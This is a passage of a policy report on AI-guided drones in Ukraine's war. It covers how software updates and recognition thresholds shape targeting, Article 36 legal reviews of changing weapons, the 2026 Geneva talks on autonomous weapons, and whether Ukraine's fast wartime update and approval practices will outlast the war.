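Crews would struggle to notice the difference themselves. Suppose the old software draws one wrong box in 20, and an update raises that to one in five on snowy roads. A crew would still have a 38 per cent chance of seeing at most one mistake in the first ten boxes, which would have been normal before the update. A run of good versions makes this worse. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people over-relied on automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

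Developers meanwhile make choices that look technical but decide what a drone attacks. Recognition software gives each object a score, and a developer sets the threshold above which it counts as a target. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold in the earlier wide-area illustration, so the software finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles instead of 90, but flags 10 per cent of the civilian ones instead of 5. The software misses fewer targets, but the share of flagged vehicles that are military falls from 49 to 33 per cent. A commander who authorises attacks on "trucks in this area" is authorising attacks on whatever the current version of the software counts as a truck.

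People also make targeting decisions when they choose the training data. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. Whoever included propane tanks among those objects made part of the targeting decision before the crew launched the drone. If Ukraine's models now focus on equipment rather than soldiers, an update could reverse that policy without a new drone or a new order to the unit.

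Updates can split responsibility among people who each knew only part of what mattered. Small Wars Journal (2026) asks whether the programmer, the commander or the government should answer when no person confirmed the target. Suppose a drone that finds its own targets destroys an army truck on Monday, its maker retrains the model on Wednesday, and an identical-looking drone running the new version hits a bus on Friday. The commander trusted Monday's result. The developer improved the model's average performance but may not have known that the unit would search a road with buses. The ministry supplied the training images, and the crew installed the version it received.

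An army could keep the commander responsible by requiring an officer to approve any software version that changes what a searching drone may attack, after reading a plain description of the change. This rule could delay a retrained model that troops urgently need. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) also considers oversight throughout a system's life alongside human control.

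Investigators would also need the exact model that flew on Friday. With that model and any surviving video, they could check whether it misclassified the bus as a military truck, and whether Monday's version would have done the same. If the developer keeps only the newest model, nobody can run that comparison.

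## Can legal review and arms control keep up with weapons that change after approval?

Legal review can keep up with frequent small updates if lawyers decide in advance which changes they will accept. A new function such as area search needs its own review, which may take longer than the function stays useful. Arms control is much further behind. In November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to work on rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules will be binding.

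### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a member state studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". A means of warfare is equipment, such as targeting software, that directly affects an army's power to attack but isn't itself a weapon. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

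A legal review can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests that lawyers who have doubts about an AI weapon could restrict it to predictable surroundings or require direct human control. If neither is enough, they may have to reject it. States usually keep their reviews secret.

More than 170 states belong to the protocol, including Ukraine, Russia and Germany, but the United States, Israel and Turkey don't. Israel and the United States review new weapons anyway, though the American government says it does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind every state. Membership doesn't guarantee compliance. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews.

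Each state judges its own weapons because states did not create an international body to assess new ones. Some proposed such a body while drafting the protocol, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

All four stages in Article 36 come before a weapon's first use. That works for a shell, which doesn't change after the army accepts it. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, calls acceptance the "natural finish line" of older reviews. Manufacturers now retrain and update AI weapons after delivery, so a review of the delivered version soon no longer covers the software in use.

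Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point to another legal basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. They read that duty as covering existing weapons as well as new ones, continuing after first use, and binding states outside the protocol. If they are right, a state has to keep assessing a weapon whose behaviour may change, whether or not an update makes it "new". Buchan accepts that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon goes into use, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36.

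### When does an update make a weapon new?

Buchan argues that a weapon counts as new after a material change, and that lawyers have to judge case by case whether a change is material. A drone doesn't need another review if its manufacturer makes it lighter to save fuel, but a program that defends a state's computer networks does if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly distinguishes "significant" changes from minor ones that don't alter a weapon's operational effects, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

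Other tests would require review of more updates. A British defence ministry document from 2016, which Buchan quotes, requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, which Buchan thinks goes further than Article 36 requires.

| Change | Test: is the change material or significant? | Test: has any use or capability changed? | Review throughout service |
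|---|---|---|---|
| New radio setting | No new review | Only if it adds something, such as range | Covered, though probably a formality |
| Retrained recognition model | Depends on how its mistakes have changed | Probably a new review | Covered |
| New area-search function | New review | New review | Covered |

The one exception for the radio setting is a drone that searches for its own targets after losing its link. A setting that makes the link fail more often also makes this drone search more often, and lawyers who approved the search as a rare last resort might not have approved it as a routine behavior.

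Area search resembles Buchan's network program that starts pursuing attackers, because the software takes over a decision that a person used to make. Area search is the easiest of the three to classify, even if its code is short.

Most of the dispute is over the retrained model. Its purpose stays the same, but it may flag more buses as targets than before, and only tests on each type of object can reveal that. So an army that skips those tests to save time can't tell whether it must conduct a legal review.

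Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles it sees, and its maker retrains it every two weeks, raising that rate by half a percentage point each time. No single update looks significant, but after ten the rate has doubled to 10 per cent. Lawyers would notice only if they compared each version with the last one they reviewed, instead of with the version before it.

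Pump Court Chambers notes that using a weapon in a different environment, or against a different class of target, may raise the legal questions again, even if the weapon itself hasn't been updated. For example, a drone that lawyers approved to search for targets along an empty stretch of front would need another review before an army sent it to a supply road with civilian traffic.

### Tyres on tanks

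At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. The other side's engineers respond with a software update, but the enemy can keep changing its disguise, so updates may have to arrive within hours. The participants asked at what point such an update requires a new legal review and how the review system could keep up. Two American military lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

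Russian crews have already put tyres on aircraft to confuse recognition software. Whether an update to counter this trick needs a legal review depends on what the software learns from it. If engineers retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres on them, and it otherwise performs as before, the weapon attacks the same class of target that lawyers approved. But the model might instead learn that a pile of tyres is a sign of a tank, and could then flag a tyre dealer's lorry or the tyres that farmers use to hold down silage covers.

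The engineers may have done the same work in both cases, so someone has to test the new version on pictures of civilian objects with tyres to tell the cases apart. The old test set may not include such pictures, because nobody needed them before the enemy changed its tanks.

McKee and Colclough don't say when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics calls for a new legal review. They recommend that the US Army decide.

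### Reviewing within a cycle of days

Repeating the legal review after every update is the most thorough option but also the slowest. If Ukraine's newly codified drone systems alone were updated monthly, they would require about 130 reviews a week. At two working days per review, that would occupy 52 lawyers full-time. If only one update in ten affected targeting and the others did not need review, about five lawyers would be enough. But if the enemy can defeat an update within a week, even a two-day review would take up more than a quarter of the time in which the update is useful.

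Lawyers can save most of that time by approving a range of changes together with the original weapon. McKee and Colclough suggest a general review of the base system, after which lawyers at theatre headquarters would check modifications. A ministry could go further and let engineers retrain a tank-detection model as often as they liked, provided that it flagged no more than 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in a fixed test. The test could take an hour.

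The weakness of an approved range is that it covers only what its drafters foresaw. Both versions of the tyre update would pass a test set that contained no civilian tyres. Buchan adds that even a very good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why the system performs well. A new search function should fall outside any approved range, because it changes who selects the target.

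Companies hold much of the evidence that reviewers need and may treat it as a trade secret, as Goussac and Liivoja point out, but contracts can require them to share it. According to *Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026), a notice from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) about its report, procurement is the phase in which armies specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A contract could require each update to come with a list of changes, test results for each type of target, and a stored copy of the model for investigators. Pump Court Chambers gives manufacturers similar advice on change logs and test evidence, and argues that such evidence will help them sell faster.

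These duties add little delay to an update cycle that lasts days, because the company can collect the evidence while it builds the update. But the company is then reporting on its own product, and someone still has to read the report. Ukrainian units that buy drones directly from manufacturers would need the same terms in their contracts.

Lawyers already working in the unit could review weapons most quickly. McKee and Colclough propose that these lawyers conduct preliminary reviews. Under their proposal, final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matures, but units would have more power to decide locally during combat. Article 36 allows this because, Buchan says, even a battlefield commander can conduct a review. According to the Lieber Institute, Germany already reviews cyber tools as part of planning an operation.

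A brigade lawyer could rule on the tyre update the same evening, and would know things that a lawyer in the capital wouldn't, such as that a tyre depot stands beside the road. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to people who do. The lawyer would also be judging software for a unit that wants to use it the next morning, and the neighbouring brigade's lawyer might reach the opposite conclusion.

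No single remedy covers all three kinds of change. Advance approval, backed by evidence from the manufacturer, suits frequent retraining, while a lawyer in the unit can better check local conditions. Area search should get a full review before the army needs it, because the quicker methods don't cover the decision to let a drone select targets alone.

### American rules, and Ukraine's gap

Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but American policy addresses updates more explicitly than the treaty does. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The Lieber Institute notes that Directive 3000.09 restates this requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, alongside the repeat safety tests described earlier.

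Under Army rules, if soldiers modify a weapon in the field and substantially change its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies and a central office of Army lawyers has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this office a "single point of failure" that cannot match the speed of innovation at the front. Among other changes, they propose a central board that would fast-track urgent cases and use AI to help sort them, though every case would still go through one central body.

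Directive 3000.09 was in force when McKee and Colclough wrote, after the 2025 symposium. Its status at the end of 2026 is less certain because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress, as it did with this one in 2023.

Ukraine has the treaty obligation but has published no comparable rule. It has neither a legal definition of an autonomous weapon nor an official policy on AI-driven ones, and codification doesn't require a legal assessment. Ukrainian lawyers may review weapons in secret, as other countries' lawyers do, but no public rule specifies which updates manufacturers must send them.

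The Ministry of Defence has given an assurance that a human makes the "final decision", but it hasn't defined that phrase, so the assurance doesn't fill this gap. A short published rule could fill it by requiring a new legal review for any update that lets a drone attack an object no person has selected.

### Two more years in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it didn't reflect all the experts' progress.

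Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting those negotiations. But on 21 November, the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) describes this as a decision to start developing international rules without settling whether they will be binding.

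*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but members decide by consensus, so a single country can block one. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reports. Both countries are developing autonomous weapons and want fewer restrictions on doing so.

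Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters at the conference, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." A maker that updates its drone every two weeks will release about 52 versions in two years.

A binding agreement would also affect drones already in service. Buchan argues that a state has to review its weapons again when its legal obligations change, so ratification could trigger a new review of models that lawyers approved years earlier.

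### Do the texts address updates?

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, covers changes to weapons in general terms. Under the draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This would cover area search and, depending on the test results, the tyre update. States should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during use, without human intervention. That wouldn't stop a manufacturer from retraining a drone overnight, because people choose to install the new version.

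*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a January 2026 consultation objected to the word "should" in the draft because it made legal reviews, testing and training only recommendations. Some of them wanted the text to recognise that AI systems change continuously, and to require new training and technical support after a modification.

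By the final session in September, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must", but that may change little. Turkey said in the session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that each state will conduct the reviews under its own existing obligations. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph adds no duty to review an update.

The draft report from the summer of 2026 also contained duties that would indirectly apply to updates. It would require states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions throughout their life and keep their targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considers these duties essential to meaningful human control. A state could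 hardly meet them with test results from a version it no longer uses.

An update can also turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon under the definition in the September report. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technical components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The chair of the talks distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. That appears to exclude terminal guidance from the definition and include area search. States could still argue about whether a drone that lacks only a small piece of search software is already "capable" of searching.

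In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points to another uncertainty. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the adopted wording covers components that merely operate together with it. Read literally, this could subject sensors and analysis software to Article 36 review because they may feed information to an autonomous weapon. If so, retraining the recognition model on a reconnaissance drone might require a legal review even though the drone carries no explosive. That would close a gap, but it would also add many updates to the review queue.

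### Can a treaty bind software?

Sceptics have a strong case on verification. Inspectors can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, but two identical drones may differ only in a file that lets one of them search for targets. A state could show inspectors the drone without the file and install the file the next day. Goussac and Liivoja note that military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments are also unlikely to open their code to rivals. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

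Much of the law of war governs what people do with weapons and doesn't depend on inspecting the weapons beforehand. The prohibition on attacking civilians, for example, applies to someone using a rifle whether or not anyone has examined it. States could likewise agree that commanders must limit the area, duration and number of attacks for any drone that searches for targets, as the December 2025 draft proposed. Such a rule wouldn't need rewriting every time the software changed.

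Some limits on targets would work just as well when weapons change. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gives the example of a bus that once carried soldiers and might still be attacked after returning to civilian use. Under these rules, an update that added people or buses to a drone's target list would be a violation however few lines of code it changed, so lawyers wouldn't have to debate whether the change was significant. Neither rule was in the draft that the ICRC reviewed in August.

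States could also share how they conduct reviews, without revealing code or results. Goussac and Liivoja see this as a way to build confidence while no verification system exists. But they stress that national reviews only apply existing law and can't settle which uses of military AI all states should prohibit.

Enforcement would still depend heavily on battlefield evidence. Ukrainian officials said they could read the Zaporizhzhia drones' target list because the computers were unencrypted, but a manufacturer that expects its drones to be inspected can encrypt the next version.

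## Will wartime practices outlast the war?

Onboard guidance will probably outlast the war, because a company that has already written the software can keep it at almost no cost. Software updates will probably become less frequent once nobody is jamming the drones every day. Whether approval will stay light is harder to predict, since some of the rules that allow it end with martial law and others stay until a government changes them.

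The war was continuing on 5 December 2026. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that the last round of US-brokered talks, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, ended without a breakthrough. The two sides had no date for the next round, and Russia had been attacking Kyiv daily. On 4 December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met online to prepare a common position, while Britain and France accused Russia of stalling.

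Davyd Arakhamia, a member of Ukraine's delegation, said after the Abu Dhabi talks that a deal was possible before the new year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). He may have known of undisclosed progress, but negotiators also have reason to sound hopeful, and by early December less than four weeks remained in the year.

Ukraine remains under martial law, which parliament extended on 26 October by 90 days, to 29 January 2027 (Костенко, 2026, *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію ще на 90 днів*). Parliament could keep extending it after a ceasefire, so wartime rules may outlast the fighting by some months.

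### Guidance software is cheap to keep

Ukraine's main training collection has five million labelled frames. At a megabyte each, they would take up five terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Tanks and artillery stay in service for decades, so a model that recognises them will go out of date slowly, though pictures of Russian disguises will do so much sooner.

Most of the reasons for guidance would also remain after the war. Any future opponent would have jammers, an army that sends most of its soldiers home will have fewer practised pilots, and interceptors will still need to react faster than a pilot can.

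The Ukrainian government expects to keep the technology. Under its draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, which runs to 2030, the armed forces would use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems on a large scale in the air, on land and at sea. A companion draft, the *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, sets a deadline of December 2027 for a shared platform for military data and a closed repository for source code and AI models.

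The repository could matter more after the war than during it. Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers, and many will probably close or merge when state orders fall. A bankrupt company's guidance code could disappear with it unless someone else holds a copy. But companies may not want to deposit their most valuable asset where competitors can reach it, so their participation depends largely on the intellectual property rules, which the plan also schedules for December 2027.

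Keeping skilled people will be harder. The strategy sets a target of training 2,000 defence specialists in AI by 2030 and lists the loss of skilled people among the main threats to its goals. Foreign arms companies would presumably be glad to hire these specialists, which would spread Ukrainian methods abroad but weaken them at home.

Russia is also planning for the long term. CSIS describes a draft strategy to build about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, which would require nearly a million people to fly, maintain and design them. The research priorities include swarm control and autonomous navigation. Much of the plan concerns civilian aircraft, and its production targets are small by wartime standards, since Ukraine alone ordered nearly two million drones in 2024. Its military value is mainly in the trained workers, factories and test ranges that Russia could use for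 weapons in a later war.

Russia plans 292 low-orbit satellites, which could reduce the need for autonomy by helping its drones stay connected. If the satellites work, Russian operators could supervise attacks far beyond the range of an ordinary radio, as Ukrainians now do through Starlink.

Area search is easier to reverse than terminal guidance because it depends more on permission than on hardware. A government could remove it from its drones with one software update and restore it with another. Ukraine's strategy calls for legal and ethical frameworks that draw on the country's experience of "autonomous warfare of high intensity", but it doesn't propose a ban. The plan schedules a working group on ethics and law, along with training for commanders, by December 2027. The group would have about a year to influence the Geneva talks before their 2028 deadline.

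### Fast updates need an opponent

Engineers change a drone's software mostly because crews report that something has stopped working. After a ceasefire, Russian jammers would no longer bring down Ukrainian drones, and the thousands of drones that film the front each day would send back far less video. Developers could still release a new version every two weeks, but they would have little evidence about what to change.

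After the war, companies with civilian customers would still collect some of the data they need to improve their models. CSIS finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that serve both civilian and security customers, because they can keep retraining their models on data from both. Developers can use this data to train a model to follow a truck through rain, but not to learn how a drone will cope with an enemy who jams its link or puts tyres on a tank.

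Armies can also simulate the enemy by jamming their own drones on a test range. They can copy the Russian jammers they already know, but Russia will keep developing new ones in secret. Neither side would know how well its drones worked against the other's newest equipment until fighting started again.

By 2028, Ukraine's draft strategy aims to get products to the field less than 12 weeks after an operational need is confirmed. The target falls to less than eight weeks by 2030. A Ukrainian defence ministry officer says major changes in drones or electronic warfare already happen every eight to 12 weeks, so the targets would roughly preserve the wartime pace.

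The strategy has no baseline for that figure, and time is counted only from when someone confirms the need, so a ministry could meet the target by confirming needs slowly. The other two defence indicators count projects and trained staff, and none of the three measures how reliably the products work. Four weeks of test flights would use up half of the eight-week limit, so an official who had to meet it would have a reason to cut testing short.

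One advantage of slower updates is that each version would make more flights before it was replaced. If a unit flew 20 missions a day and a new version came every 13 weeks, each version would make 1,820 flights. If none went wrong, testers could show that the error rate was below about 0.16 per cent. At Jajcay's estimate of $500 a flight, this would cost $910,000 per version. In peacetime, testers would have the time they now lack, but they would have to ask for the money while defence budgets were falling.

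### Adoption by other armies

The Pentagon wants to build fast adaptation into a permanent organisation. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to overcome a procurement system that can't keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

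Each armed service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

People whose budgets and careers depend on new commands have a reason to preserve them after the original need has passed. The memo directed the services to create career fields for robotics. A soldier who can spend 20 years in drone units will keep skills that Ukraine's mobilised pilots may lose within months of going home.

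The command's name suggests a stronger focus on autonomy than its mission does. The memo describes the mission as building "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a pilot flies by hand. The command is therefore good evidence that the United States wants cheap drones and quicker procurement, but weak evidence that it will let drones choose their targets. The milestones Vincent reports concern staff, legal powers and the choice of a commander, not testing.

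A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. Under the memo's fallback, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. The next secretary could take those powers back just as easily, so a command with its own statute would be much more likely to last.

Other armies are learning directly from Ukraine, which has signed "Drone Deals" with several countries. Militarnyi's *Exporting Combat Experience* (2026) presents these deals as a way to turn combat experience into international cooperation. In November, two Ukrainian defence companies won NATO tenders for the first time (Safronov, *Two Ukrainian Companies Win NATO Tenders for the First Time*, 2026).

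Foreign buyers will find drones and software easier to adopt than Ukraine's way of changing them, because an army at peace has no crews who lose drones to a new jammer and call the manufacturer the same day. If Ukraine's own updates slow down after the war, the experience it sells will become less current each year.

### Approval rules with different lifespans

Some of Ukraine's simplified weapons approval does not depend on the war. The government first shortened the review of new drones by amending general supply rules from 2015, and it could leave those amendments in place after the war.

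The export procedure in Resolution No. 875 is the clearest case of a rule that ends with the war. The cabinet approved it on 1 July 2026 for the period of martial law. AMV Law Offices summarises the main changes on Chambers, a legal directory. The State Export Control Service must decide within 30 days, compared with up to 90 before. Most applications no longer go to an interagency commission, and if the defence ministry or an intelligence service misses its deadline, it is treated as having consented.

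The export procedure covers only goods that the ministry has codified or the armed forces have adopted. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, finished goods also need a contract worth more than 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000. The buyer must be in a country with a Drone Deal, and the product must not be on a list of goods critical to Ukraine's defence. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* put the number of Drone Deal countries at nine on 8 July, including Saudi Arabia, Denmark and the Netherlands.

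Linking exports to codification gives manufacturers a reason to keep the codification system after the war. Companies that once codified a drone to sell it to their own army would codify it to sell it abroad, and would lobby to keep the review short. But the link ends with the resolution. The older export rules remain in force, so when martial law ends, manufacturers would return to the longer procedure unless the government adopts a replacement for the shorter one.

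Ukraine's operational plan schedules a "flexible export control regime" for December 2028. If martial law ended on 29 January 2027, manufacturers could have to wait almost two years for the new regime while orders from their own army were falling.

The fast-track procedure produced no permits in its first three months, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). In September the government still hadn't finished the lists of critical goods and eligible countries, Laichter (2026) reports in *Why Ukraine's fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*.

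Manufacturers also object to the fee, which is 20 per cent of the value of finished products and 30 per cent for components. On state orders, Ukraine lets drone makers earn a profit of up to 25 per cent of production cost. A drone that costs $100 to build therefore sells to the state for at most $125, and a 20 per cent fee on that price would take the entire $25 profit.

A 20 per cent fee would be much less of a threat to an exporter that can charge foreign prices. Laichter compares a Ukrainian FPV drone that an army unit bought for about $513 with the $4,500 the Pentagon has set for a drone with similar key specifications. At the American price, the manufacturer would still receive $3,600 after the fee.

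For components, however, a 30 per cent fee can wipe out the profit. Anastasiia Mishkina, who heads the industry association Tech Force in UA, gives the example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to make and competes with a Chinese one priced at $150. If the Ukrainian company matches that price, it keeps $105 after the fee, $15 less than the sensor cost to make. Mishkina warns that Ukraine could waste its technological lead while foreign competitors attract the investment. She represents the companies that pay the fee, but her calculation supports her argument about components.

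### Pressure for stricter checks

Foreign buyers may demand more testing even if Ukraine doesn't. The Ukrainian company F-Drones won an American order for 2,000 strike drones after coming sixth of 25 entrants in a US trial in February, according to DeepState, a Ukrainian group that tracks the war. The Bundeswehr ran its own verification of Virtus, a drone Ukraine already flies. Manufacturers that have to produce test evidence for these buyers will also have it for the Ukrainian army, even if codification requires little.

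Under Resolution No. 875, a state that imports Ukrainian military technology must also guarantee that Ukraine will receive information about later changes to the goods made with it, including software changes. A factory in Denmark that retrained a Ukrainian recognition model every two weeks could have to report 26 times a year. No published Ukrainian rule clearly requires the same of a factory in Kharkiv that supplies the Ukrainian army.

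Peace would bring back other rules. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since the invasion, so a developer who tests a jammed drone there doesn't have to worry about airliners. Once civilian flights resume, test flights will need reserved airspace, and a stray drone could close an airport. If a test drone hits a house in peacetime, the family will expect compensation, and insurers will ask the manufacturer how it tested the software. Armies usually fly under their own rules, so these demands would mostly affect companies' test flights and civilian versions of their drones.

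Even Russia expects more formal rules. CSIS reports that Russia's draft aviation strategy would create a certification regime for drones and AI-enabled autonomous systems, and that a separate draft on AI would require insurance in some experimental programmes. But Russia also wants to replace foreign drones with its own, and officials could use certification to keep foreign products out without making Russian ones safer.

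### Signs of which way each practice is going

After a ceasefire, investigators would have much less wreckage to examine, so contracts, published rules and software records would become the main evidence.

| Practice | Sign that it is lasting | Sign that it is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Peacetime contracts require drones to finish an attack without a link | Armies buy mainly cable drones or ones with satellite links |
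| Area search | Armies publish rules for it and train commanders to set search areas | Governments order its removal, or a treaty restricts it |
| Frequent updates | Contracts pay for new versions every few weeks, and units exist to jam their own side's drones | Manufacturers release one version a year, in step with the budget |
| Light approval | The government reissues Resolution No. 875 without the martial-law limit, and manufacturers still certify their own quality | State inspectors return to factories, and the ministry requires tests for software changes |

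Some signs that wartime practices have lasted are ambiguous. A rising number of codified drones could mean that approval requirements are still light, or only that exporters need the paperwork. A shorter time between identifying a need and fielding a weapon, which would be a success under Ukraine's strategy, could come from faster contracting or from less testing. Publishing the number of test flights behind each version would show whether testing had been cut.

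The earliest evidence could come on 29 January 2027, when the current term of martial law expires. If parliament extends it again, Resolution No. 875 stays in force and the government has more time to write a successor. If it doesn't, the rules applied to the next company seeking an export permit will show whether Ukraine had a successor ready.
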